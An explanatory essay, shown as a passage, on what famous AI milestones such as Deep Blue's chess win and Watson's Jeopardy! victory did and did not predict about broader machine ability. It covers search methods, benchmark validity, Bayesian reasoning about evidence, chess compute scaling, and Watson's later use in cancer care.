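# What Famous AI Milestones Predicted: Chess, Jeopardy, Go, the Turing Test, Protein Folding and Laundry

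## How people reason from one task to wider ability

Since the 1950s, researchers, companies and journalists have treated success at single tasks as a sign that artificial intelligence (AI) had arrived or soon would. A *milestone task* is a publicly recognisable task that people use in this way. Chess was an early favourite. In a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a 1983 history, which says the first AI researchers believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". Some AI companies now make a similar inference for safety, treating certain test results as triggers for stronger safeguards.

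The six milestones span almost three decades. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sae Dol at the board game Go. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved protein folding, the 50-year-old problem of predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and must say which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026) reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that judges did no better than chance against three AI systems, one of them OpenAI's GPT-4.5.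 In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots folding laundry under the control of its model π0. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written soon after the rise of ChatGPT, had listed folding laundry among the tasks AI had not yet mastered.

Tasks like these get attention partly because anyone can follow them. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) argued for using games to test AI, partly because people understand what a player is doing, most of the public knows what a game is, and the score makes clear how well the player did. In their view, theorem proving is neither easy to understand nor familiar to the public. A match also ends with a result that needs no interpretation, such as Deep Blue's win by 3.5 points to 2.5.

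Most of the six tasks are hard for people, so a machine that succeeds at them looks impressive. Laundry is the exception, and it interests roboticists because it is easy for people but hard for robots. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that it is easier to give a computer an adult's skill at checkers than a one-year-old's skill at seeing and moving.

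A task can have a clear finish without being important. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, contrasts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks) with the atomic bomb. Building the bomb made sense as a milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and because the weapon had an immediate effect on the world. Famous AI tasks also have results that are easy to see, but showing that they affect the world takes a separate argument.

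### The methods behind the milestones

Deep Blue relied mainly on *search*. It tried a possible move, then each reply to it, then each reply to that, scored the resulting positions, and played the move that led to the best outcome its opponent could not prevent. IBM's history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, gives its speed as 200 million positions a second.

A *neural network* consists of many simple numerical units joined in layers, and nobody writes its rules. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit the examples. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957, which had a single layer and took 50 attempts to learn to sort cards into left and right. Mitchell explains that networks with many layers began to work well only around 2010, when researchers gained access to huge datasets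 from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples. It acts, receives a score, and changes so that actions that scored well become more likely. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1956 learned this way and became a better player than Samuel. AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with neural networks and search. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) writes in the anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo learned plausible moves first from human experts' games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, so its search only had to examine the promising moves.

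Deep Blue and AlphaGo are *special-purpose systems* because engineers built or trained each of them for one task or a narrow family of tasks. AlphaFold 2 is another, and Hassabis describes DeepMind's scientific models as "highly specialized". GPT-4.5, by contrast, is a *large language model*, a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually with further training on feedback. Such a model is a *general-purpose model* because people use it for translation, programming, legal questions and many other tasks without engineers having built it for each one.

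Between the famous events, researchers measure progress with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, because everybody faces the same items and can rerun the test cheaply. People also infer wider abilities from benchmark results, and the names of the tests encourage this. After machines passed the human score on tests such as the "Stanford Question Answering Dataset", news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were "getting better than humans at reading". Mitchell objects that the tests cover only limited versions of the skills in their titles and that a program can often score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the items.

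Specialists call the missing property *construct validity*, meaning that a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, called for better practice in establishing it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank the same models. Tests labeled "reasoning" agreed with tests of other abilities, such as knowledge, about as closely as with each other, so the labels may not identify separate abilities.

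### Four kinds of prediction

Someone who hears that a machine has won at Go might draw any of four conclusions, and public discussion rarely keeps them apart.

People who see a system win might conclude that it has *broad ability* and can do many other things. Or they might conclude that the *method* would work elsewhere, even if the system itself can only play Go. Hassabis says he drew this conclusion at the match in Seoul, where he saw that the technology was ready for scientific problems. People might also expect *practical effects*, as Ken Jennings did, at least in jest. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* records his remark, after losing to Watson, that quiz contestant might be the first job it made redundant but would not be the last. Finally, forecasters might bring forward the *dates* of other predictions because AlphaGo won a decade before many experts had thought possible.

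The phrase "first step" blurs the differences between these claims. In Mitchell's examples, admirers hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM presented Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was called a "step toward general intelligence". She calls this habit the "first-step fallacy", a term from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and repeats his brother Stuart's joke that it is like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. This is a good objection to claims about broad ability but a weaker one to claims about method, since a method can be useful in a second field without leading anywhere near general intelligence.

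### Six assumptions

A single success is compatible with many generalisations. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green. Every one of them is also "grue", an invented word for things that are green if somebody examines them before a certain date and blue if nobody does. The evidence fits both words equally well, yet they give opposite predictions for the next emerald after that date. In the same way, a good score on a legal test fits "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about a supplied text" and "recognising patterns in familiar questions", and further items of the same type may never separate them. Whoever extends the result has to choose a description, and the choice rests on assumptions. For milestone tasks there are six:

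- *Necessity*: nothing can do the task well without broad ability.
- *Realism*: the conditions of the test resemble the conditions of use.
- *Reach*: the method that did this task will do others.
- *Timing*: success comes before the thing people expect it to announce.
- *Impact*: the task was what held its field back.
- *Dependability*: the system can repeat its success at a useful speed and cost.

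Different predictions from a milestone depend on different assumptions. The claim that the winning system has broad ability assumes that the task can't be done without it. Treating the method as a wider advance assumes that it will work on other tasks. Predicting practical effects assumes that the test resembles real use, that doing the task well would make a difference there, and that the system is reliable. Using a milestone to date later advances assumes that they will follow it after a predictable interval.

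In people, general ability is very nearly necessary for skill at a task like chess, which probably explains why inferring one from the other feels so natural. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it superbly must have learned it through a general ability to learn, which they can also use for other things. A machine can acquire the skill without that ability, because its engineers can write their own understanding of the task into the program or supply nearly unlimited practice. In either case, as Chollet puts it, they "buy" the skill. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that correct answers on a test do not settle whether a system used general intelligence to produce them.

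The Winograd Schema Challenge was designed to be a task that programs could do only with common sense. It asked them what a pronoun refers to in a sentence. In the classic example, city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, guessed in 2011 that a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve the challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that he was right. The student was the paper's first author, whose system was the first to do much better than chance and come close to human performance. The survey concludes that solving the puzzles does not stand in for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence".

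A fair test can still be unrealistic. A model may do well on legal questions that come with the relevant text, but a lawyer needs someone to find the current law, compare sources and write a memo with citations. Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (statements the model makes up) because the tools looked up documents before answering. A preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

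Techniques developed for games have a mixed record of working on other problems. Researchers once expected those of computer chess to carry over to real-world problems, but Schaul and colleagues' verdict is "well, no". IBM says Deep Blue's architecture found uses in financial modelling and drug development. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because IBM describes the part that carried over as fast parallel computing, which owes little to chess. Judgments about wider use can also be premature. Chollet wrote in 2019 that neither AlphaGo nor its successor AlphaZero had found an application outside board games, but by 2026 Hassabis could point to AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements with AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms.

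A *leading indicator* appears before the event it is meant to predict, and a *lagging indicator* appears afterwards. AI as Normal Technology predicts that AI will have large effects long before any system is humanlike in every respect, since current systems far exceed people at some things and fall short of a toddler at others. If that is right, a test of complete humanlikeness would be a lagging indicator and would give no warning of those effects.

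An AI system's impact depends as much on the field as on the system. Before an ability changes an industry, people have to develop products around it, train workers, reorganise firms and settle the legal questions. According to the same essay, this took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Where one of those steps is the main obstacle, automating the famous task changes little. The essay also makes the stronger claim that producing new findings is not the bottleneck in science, and protein folding is a test of that claim.

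Dependability is whether a system keeps performing well after the match. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Chollet recounts that when OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. The system had also learned a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters instead of the full game's more than 100.

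Good evidence for one assumption does not make up for a gap in another. If someone gives realism, impact and dependability an 80% chance each, and the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Reynolds adds a problem that this calculation leaves out, which is that separate studies may support separate steps without showing that one step leads to the next. One team may test a bare model on exam questions while another tests a finished product with a lawyer checking its work. Both may call what they measured "legal reasoning", but neither study shows that the exam score predicts the quality of the checked work.

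### How far one success should move belief

An assumption can be shaky and the success can still count as evidence. Its strength depends on how much more probable the success is if the larger claim is true than if it is false. The *likelihood ratio* expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = (probability of success if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of success if the claim is false)

The odds on the claim after the success equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

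Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that broad ability in machines is near. They also think a machine is 90% likely to pass the milestone if broad ability is near, and 60% likely to pass it if not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so a pass raises the odds to 1.5 to 4 and the probability to about 27%. If the 60% were 10% instead, the ratio would be 9, and a pass would raise the odds to 9 to 4 and the probability to about 69%.

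| Chance of success if broad ability is near | Chance of success if it is not near | Likelihood ratio | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% | 3% |

The difference between the two rows comes entirely from the second column, the chance that a machine passes without broad ability being near. If broad ability were strictly necessary for the task, that chance would be zero, and a success would prove that broad ability was near. The other figure matters much less. A truly intelligent machine would surely play good chess, but that gives us very little reason to think broad ability is near when a machine plays good chess.

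Once a task becomes famous, teams tend to set out to do that task and nothing else. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* records a 2015 complaint by Dan Weld, a computer scientist, that researchers would work out how to game narrow tests without making real progress in the field. Chollet sees the same effect on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, where the winning models are often too specialised to the contest to be used on the real version of the problem.

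Failing a task can be fairly good evidence that a machine lacks broad ability, even when passing it would be poor evidence that the machine has it. In the upper row of the table, passing the milestone multiplies the odds of broad ability by only 1.5, but failing it divides them by four, because a machine with broad ability would very probably have passed. Sceptics therefore had a respectable argument from chess while no computer could play it well, and that argument was much stronger than the one enthusiasts gained once a computer could.

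## Chess and the idea that some tasks require intelligence

People treated skill at chess as a sign of a good mind long before computers existed. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, describes chess as a game of kings and scholars, which thinkers from Goethe to Benjamin Franklin used as a metaphor for war, romance and politics. Early AI researchers built an argument on this reputation. In a 1958 paper, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and argued that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. Simon was still making this argument in 1973.

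Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a November 1957 speech in Pittsburgh, printed as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). A computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, another would write music that critics took seriously, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

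Chess topped the list, but Simon and Newell based the whole forecast on a theory of problem solving in general. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that they thought they had the beginnings of such a theory, which would explain how people use rules of thumb when no systematic procedure will work. Simon admitted that working examples were "still very few". One program found proofs of theorems, another played fair checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. He expected the same theory to produce the chess champion, the composer and the mathematician, so he had reason to expect them at about the same time.

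The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated the necessity assumption more bluntly in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and self-reference. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes his prediction that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. Some programs might be able to, Hofstadter wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence", and one of them might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

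It was reasonable to believe that playing chess well required intelligence. A chess game lasts about 84 plies (a ply is one move by one player), and Ensmenger gives an average of 38 legal moves at each. The number of possible games therefore has more than 130 digits, and no computer will ever examine them all. A strong program seemed to need a strong player's sense of which few moves deserve attention.

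### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue did not need most of that sense because it was fast enough to examine a great many bad moves. Programmers call this search minimax, which evaluates each move against the opponent's best reply, and they make it practical by pruning.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a chess machine examine fewer lines of play without making its final choice worse. Suppose the machine has found that move A leaves it slightly ahead whatever the opponent does. It then considers move B, and the first reply it checks wins the opponent a knight. It can reject B without checking the other replies, because the opponent could always choose that one. With 38 moves at each turn, looking six plies ahead means about 3 billion lines of play. If the machine tries the best moves first, it has to score only about 110,000 of them.

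The search usually stops well before the end of the game, so the machine has to score the position it reaches. An *evaluation function* does this by adding up points for the pieces on the board, the safety of the king and many other features. Deep Blue's evaluation function could recognise roughly 8,000 patterns. The engineers tuned it largely by hand, and Distillations' *Thinking Machines* describes how they drew on the knowledge of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also had the machine search further along forcing lines, such as a series of checks, where stopping at a fixed depth would give a misleading score.

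Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built Deep Blue at IBM, listed a special chess chip first among the reasons for its success. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Deep Blue's 480 chips could have searched about a billion positions a second if none ever sat idle. The whole machine searched only 200 million, because processors that share a search spend some of their time waiting for one another.

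At the start of a game, Deep Blue could often skip the search. Grandmasters had prepared a book of about 4,000 opening positions, and the machine could also use a database of 700,000 grandmaster games. For the endgame, it had stored results for every position with five or fewer pieces.

An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. In the May 1997 rematch, Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws.

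### A second way to play

People who thought chess required general intelligence had in mind one way of playing it well. *The game of chess* (Simon and Schaeffer, 1992) describes two. A player with limited computing power can use a lot of it on a few variations or a little on each of many. Deep Blue used the second method, but people have to use the first. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second.

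Simon explained the failure of his own forecast in much the same way. He had helped design a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking, and in a 1996 interview carried by The Spokesman-Review, *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said he had not understood that computers would match people through brute force. He still believed that Deep Blue was thinking, because it combined brute force with some ability to recognise and discard useless moves.

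Deep Blue was certainly not thinking about anything beyond which move to make. Davis, a computer scientist, lists questions about chess that it had no means of answering, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square will ever be on a white one. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, adds that it could not recognise a chess piece or pick one up, which, according to Moravec's paradox, may be harder than playing chess.

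Deep Blue was a clear counterexample to the claim that chess requires broad ability, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. But most of the evidence predated the match. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), from a discussion at an international AI conference, already described computers as having reached grandmaster level, and gave "brute force works, why work on anything else?" as one reason for the field's lack of interest. Programs had improved from amateur to grandmaster strength without gaining any other ability. By 1997, a win was nearly as probable without broad ability as with it, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

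Davis tried to save part of Hofstadter's idea after the 1996 match. He argued that Kasparov had won by thinking beyond the game itself to find and exploit the machine's weaknesses. A year later, that advantage was no longer enough for Kasparov to win. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and argued that even then a reasoner who can abstract would have creative powers far beyond one who can't. That may well be true, but it is a claim about abilities other than playing chess.

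Expert impressions of the machine were poor evidence too. In 1996, Kasparov's adviser Frederick Friedel thought he could detect the beginning of intelligence in its play ("You can smell it"). In the first game of the rematch, Deep Blue made a strange sacrifice, the sort of desperate play Kasparov expected only from a human, and he suspected that IBM had cheated. Distillations reports Campbell's explanation, made public long afterwards, that the program had failed to choose a best move and a safeguard had made it play one at random.

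### What more computing power bought

Chess did support one kind of prediction very well. Elo ratings measure players' strength based on their results against rated opponents. According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012), an average club player has about 1,500 points, Kasparov's best was 2,851, and a player who scores 75% against a group of opponents is performing 200 points above the group's average.

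Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points:

rating gain ≈ 242 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

Doubling computing power was associated with a chess rating about 73 points higher, and a hundredfold increase with a rating 484 points higher. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings.

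A chess program's strength grows by equal steps as its computing grows by multiples, because each extra ply of search multiplies the work. Prost reports that in experiments with the program Belle, searching one ply deeper added about 200 rating points. With 38 legal moves per position and ideal pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about the square root of 38, or roughly six. Gaining 200 points for six times the computing is equivalent to gaining about 250 points for ten times, which is close to what Thompson and colleagues measured.

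IBM's engineers used a similar rule, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, to plan the hardware they would need to beat Kasparov. An outsider could have made a similar forecast by extending the trend in ratings. The program MacHack played at about 1,500 in the mid-1960s, and Thompson and colleagues find that programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year. At that pace they would have reached Kasparov's peak rating shortly after 2000. That average was calculated in hindsight, but Prost describes the progress as strikingly linear, so a line drawn in the 1980s would probably not have been far off. Simon's prediction, based on a theory of human thought, was 30 years too early. McDermott, who taught AI, told his students in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans.

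The 88% figure probably overstates the contribution of hardware. Software improved over the same decades, so the correlation with computing power includes some of the effect of better software. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite a test in which a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Hsu wrote in 1999 that a much faster chip might make it possible to beat the champion with a desktop machine, but by that test, better software could have done so on a desktop already on sale before the match.

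The same study found that Go programs, weather forecasts, protein structure predictions and oil exploration also needed exponentially more computing power to improve steadily. So chess was a fair guide to how other hard computing problems would improve with faster machines, though it was almost no help in predicting when machines would be able to hold a conversation.

### Racing fruit flies

The reliance on hardware annoyed John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly. In *AI as Sport*, published a month after Deep Blue's win, McCarthy (1997) complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. That would have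 produced some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy named three human methods he thought machines would need for harder problems. People consider only the promising moves. They also reason by analogy, so once they find that a move is bad in one position, they reject it in similar positions until something changes. And they divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, study each part, and then consider how the parts affect each other. Early programs used the first two methods. Programmers dropped the first, selective search, around 1969 because it sometimes threw out good moves and faster computers made it unnecessary (Deep Blue kept a little of it deep in its search tree). As for analogy, McCarthy wrote that the programs of his day spent most of their time "rejecting the same moves millions of times apiece".

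He illustrated what was missing by imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as normal chess because they would divide the board into parts, while existing kinds of programs could not search it deeply. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programs could win only by having better ideas. The test on the 1994 computer supports one of his claims, that champion-level play was possible with enormously less computation than Deep Blue used. He made a stronger claim about Go, that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary", which is the same kind of claim people had made about chess.

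The historian Ensmenger largely agrees with McCarthy. He argues that judging programs by tournament results drew researchers towards deep search and away from methods with wider use, and that computer chess "ultimately produced little in terms of fundamental theoretical insights". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had hoped for more in 1950, when he wrote that a solution to computer chess might "act as a wedge in attacking other problems".

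*The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (American Scientist, 2012) quotes a counterargument from Jonathan Schaeffer, whose checkers program became world champion. He says perhaps the biggest contribution of game programs was the finding that heavy search can produce excellent results with very little knowledge of the subject, and he points to uses in bioinformatics and optimisation. Brian Hayes, who wrote the essay, was drawn to McCarthy's position but found it hard to defend, because programs modelled on human thought had so far been less fruitful. McCarthy seems right that chess programmers learned little about how people think, but whether they wasted their time depends on whether that was what they should have been trying to learn.

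### Chess after the match

Computers changed professional chess well before they could beat a champion. In January 1987 Kasparov had two days to prepare for a simultaneous match against a team of eight in Hamburg. Prost quotes his account of finding 192 of his opponents' games in a computer database in about ten minutes, a job that could have taken his trainers days. Kasparov won six games and drew two. Chess engines were still too weak to help him. Someone waiting for a machine to win the world title would have missed this change, because preparation depended on finding old games quickly, which didn't require a machine that could play.

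As chess engines grew stronger, they became useful to experts. By the early 2000s players were using them to test opening ideas and check their own games for blunders, and amateurs could play an expert opponent at home. Engines later became much stronger than any human. Thompson and colleagues give the program Stockfish 13 a rating of 3,547 in 2021, which is 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. DeepMind's AlphaZero showed in 2017 that a program could rely more on evaluation and less on deep search. Some players also used engines to cheat, and the French chess federation suspended three titled players for doing so after the 2010 Olympiad.

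Kasparov responded in 1998 with "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. Distillations describes these teams of human and machine, or "centaurs", as almost always better than a person or a machine alone. That may have been true when engines still made mistakes that a grandmaster could spot, but a person would probably add little to an engine rated 665 points above the best player in history.

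People kept playing chess after computers became good at it, because they had never played to supply the world with good moves. In 1999, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part in a single internet game against Kasparov, voting on the moves for "the world".

### The AI effect

Researchers call the tendency to stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it the *AI effect*. Schaul and colleagues list arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving as abilities that people took as signs of intelligence until machines surpassed humans at them. People who complain about the AI effect say that sceptics can never be proved wrong, because they change the test whenever a machine passes it.

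Shannon wrote in 1950 that a machine that played chess well would force people either to "admit the possibility of mechanized thinking" or to narrow their idea of thinking. The builders of Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, presented the same two options in Scientific American about 40 years later.

When Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He thought no less of Kasparov. He explained that a machine could play chess without thinking deeply, the way one can fly without flapping one's wings.

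In 1979, nobody knew whether chess could be played well without general intelligence. Hofstadter thought it couldn't, and when he turned out to be wrong, he said so. It would be unfair to call this moving the goalposts, because anyone who learns that a task can be done without broad ability ought to stop treating success at it as a sign of that ability. Deep Blue's inability to answer Davis's questions about bishops and checkmate also gives the revised view some support, however one defines intelligence. If Deep Blue had been able to answer them, Hofstadter would have had much less reason to change his mind.

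He then told the same reporter that music and literature, unlike chess, require a soul. This was another claim about what a task requires, and he had no better evidence for it than for the one he was giving up. In the same article, Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go or a tax return that did not lead to an audit.

McDermott objected to another habit among the sceptics. Many commentators denied Deep Blue any intelligence because it searched "blindly", without understanding the position. McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not intelligent, and that a brain's neurons would look just as blind if people could watch them at work. Seeing how a machine does something is therefore no reason to withdraw credit for it. He turned Hofstadter's image to the opposite purpose.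 Nobody denies that an airplane flies just because its wings stay still, he argued, so nobody should deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess just because it works differently from a person. The two men disagree about whether to call it thinking when a machine plays good chess by a different method from ours. They hardly differ on what the win implied for other tasks, since McDermott too called Deep Blue unintelligent, because it was so narrow.

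"Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" Hofstadter said in a 2013 profile, which Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* excerpts. He complained that its play revealed nothing about how people understand a chessboard. Large language models later surprised him. In remarks that *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces, he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. This time he raised his opinion of the machine instead of lowering his opinion of the task, as he had with chess. He had some reason to treat the two differently, because a language model can do many things that nobody built it for, such as talk about poetry.

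## Jeopardy and the move from contest to useful work

After Deep Blue, IBM wanted a second public challenge that would attract as much attention as chess but be more relevant to its business. Companies keep much of what they know in written documents, and a search engine only lists documents for somebody to read. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a machine that would instead give a precise answer to a question in ordinary language and justify it. The paper names health care among the fields where such a machine could help professionals make urgent decisions. A win at *Jeopardy!* would be good evidence that it could do so only if quiz clues resembled the questions professionals ask, which is the realism assumption.

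In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear a clue in the form of a statement, and the first to press a buzzer may respond. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it. The clues cover almost any subject, and many depend on wordplay. In a sample of 20,000 clues, IBM's engineers found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "country" or "film". The 200 most common covered less than half the sample, so writing special rules for each type would have been of limited use. When the engineers tried a question-answering system that IBM had been developing for six years, it got 13% of the clues right.

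### How Watson answered a clue

Watson first parsed the clue's grammar and looked for the word that named the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling. It also split some clues into parts. The answer to one clue was the farthest north of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States, so Watson had to find the four (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) before it could choose between them.

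Next, Watson generated candidate answers, mostly by searching a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and literary works. It had no access to the web during play. This step produced several hundred candidates, nearly all of them wrong. For about 85% of questions, the right answer was somewhere in the top 250. If the search missed it, Watson could not answer correctly, because the later steps only chose among these candidates.

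A quick filter cut the list to about 100 candidate answers, and Watson then searched for evidence about each one. More than 50 scoring programs assessed the evidence in different ways. For a clue about a man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, the search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counted matching words rated Ford and Nixon about equally, since both names are in the sentence. Another compared who did what to whom and scored Nixon higher. Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, one of them ruled out Henry David Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

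Finally, Watson merged answers that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each answer's scores into an estimate of how likely it was to be right. It had learned from practice questions with known answers how much weight to give each score.

The estimate for the best answer largely determined whether Watson buzzed. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right and *v* is the value of the clue, then

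expected gain from answering = *p* × *v* − (1 − *p*) × *v* = (2*p* − 1) × *v*

So answering gains money on average when *p* is above 50%. Watson's strategy also depended on the state of the game, since a player who is far behind has reason to accept worse gambles.

Ferrucci and colleagues measured this skill by *precision*, the share of attempted questions that a system gets right. A system that knows 40% of the answers can reach 80% precision by attempting half of the questions, provided that half includes every question it knows. By 2010 Watson's precision was about 85% when it answered 70% of the clues. During his record run of 74 wins, Ken Jennings answered 62% and got 92% of those right, although he also had to beat two opponents to the buzzer. An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one question on a single processor. The engineers cut this to three to five seconds by spreading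 the work over 2,500 processor cores.

### The match

IBM hosted the match at its research laboratory in Yorktown, New York, on January 14, 2011, and Ferrucci (2013) recalls that it aired a month later. Watson finished the two games with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. Ferrucci's team had warned that so few games could not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well a system answers questions, partly because a few large bets can decide the result. The team's tests on more than 2,000 unseen clues were better evidence of Watson's ability.

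Watson made its best-known mistake at the end of the first game, when every player has to answer. The category was U.S. cities and the right answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "Toronto". Its confidence was low and it had bet only $947, so the mistake hardly mattered.

The format made the job easier in several ways. Most clues had one accepted answer, a short fact, so the engineers could mark thousands of practice answers automatically. Watson received each clue as clean text, and IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures, sound or spoken instructions. Except on a few special clues, Watson could stay silent without losing money when it was unsure. A player who presses the buzzer before a light comes on has to wait half a second, and Watson could respond to the light faster and more consistently than a person. Jennings and Rutter surely knew many of the answers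 that Watson gave first, so the winning margin partly measured reaction time.

Brian Hayes, in American Scientist, called Watson's performance "dazzling" but could not tell how much of it came from analysing meaning. For one clue, contestants had to name the object on your wall that is right twice a day even when broken. Watson might have reasoned about 12-hour clocks, or it might have found the phrase "right twice a day" in a list of children's riddles. Either method works in a quiz, but the difference matters more in medicine, because nobody has already written down the answer for a new patient.

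### Watson goes into medicine

The day after the last broadcast, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance announced that they would adapt Watson for doctors and expected the first products in 18 to 24 months. In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer". Its Oncology Expert Advisor was supposed to draw on patients' records and the medical literature to recommend treatments, starting with leukaemia.

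Auditors from the University of Texas System reviewed the project in 2016. They found that MD Anderson had paid outside firms $62.1 million, including $39.2 million to IBM, and that its doctors were not using the system to treat patients. The hospital had meanwhile moved to new medical records software, and nobody had connected the Advisor to it. The auditors examined contracts and payments, and said they were giving no opinion on the system's scientific basis or abilities. Their report is therefore good evidence that the project failed, but not that the system's advice was bad.

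IBM developed its commercial product, Watson for Oncology, with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. Most published studies measured how often the program agreed with local doctors. In a study of 638 breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, the treatment chosen by the hospital's specialists was in one of the first two groups 73% of the time. After the specialists reviewed the disagreements, partly to allow for newer treatments, the figure rose to 93%. In a study in China, agreement was 96% for ovarian cancer but 12% for stomach cancer.

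Agreement with doctors is a poor measure of whether such a product is useful. If the program always agrees with them, it gives them nothing new. When it disagrees, a count of agreements isn't enough to tell who was right. Neither study tested whether patients did better when their doctors used the program.

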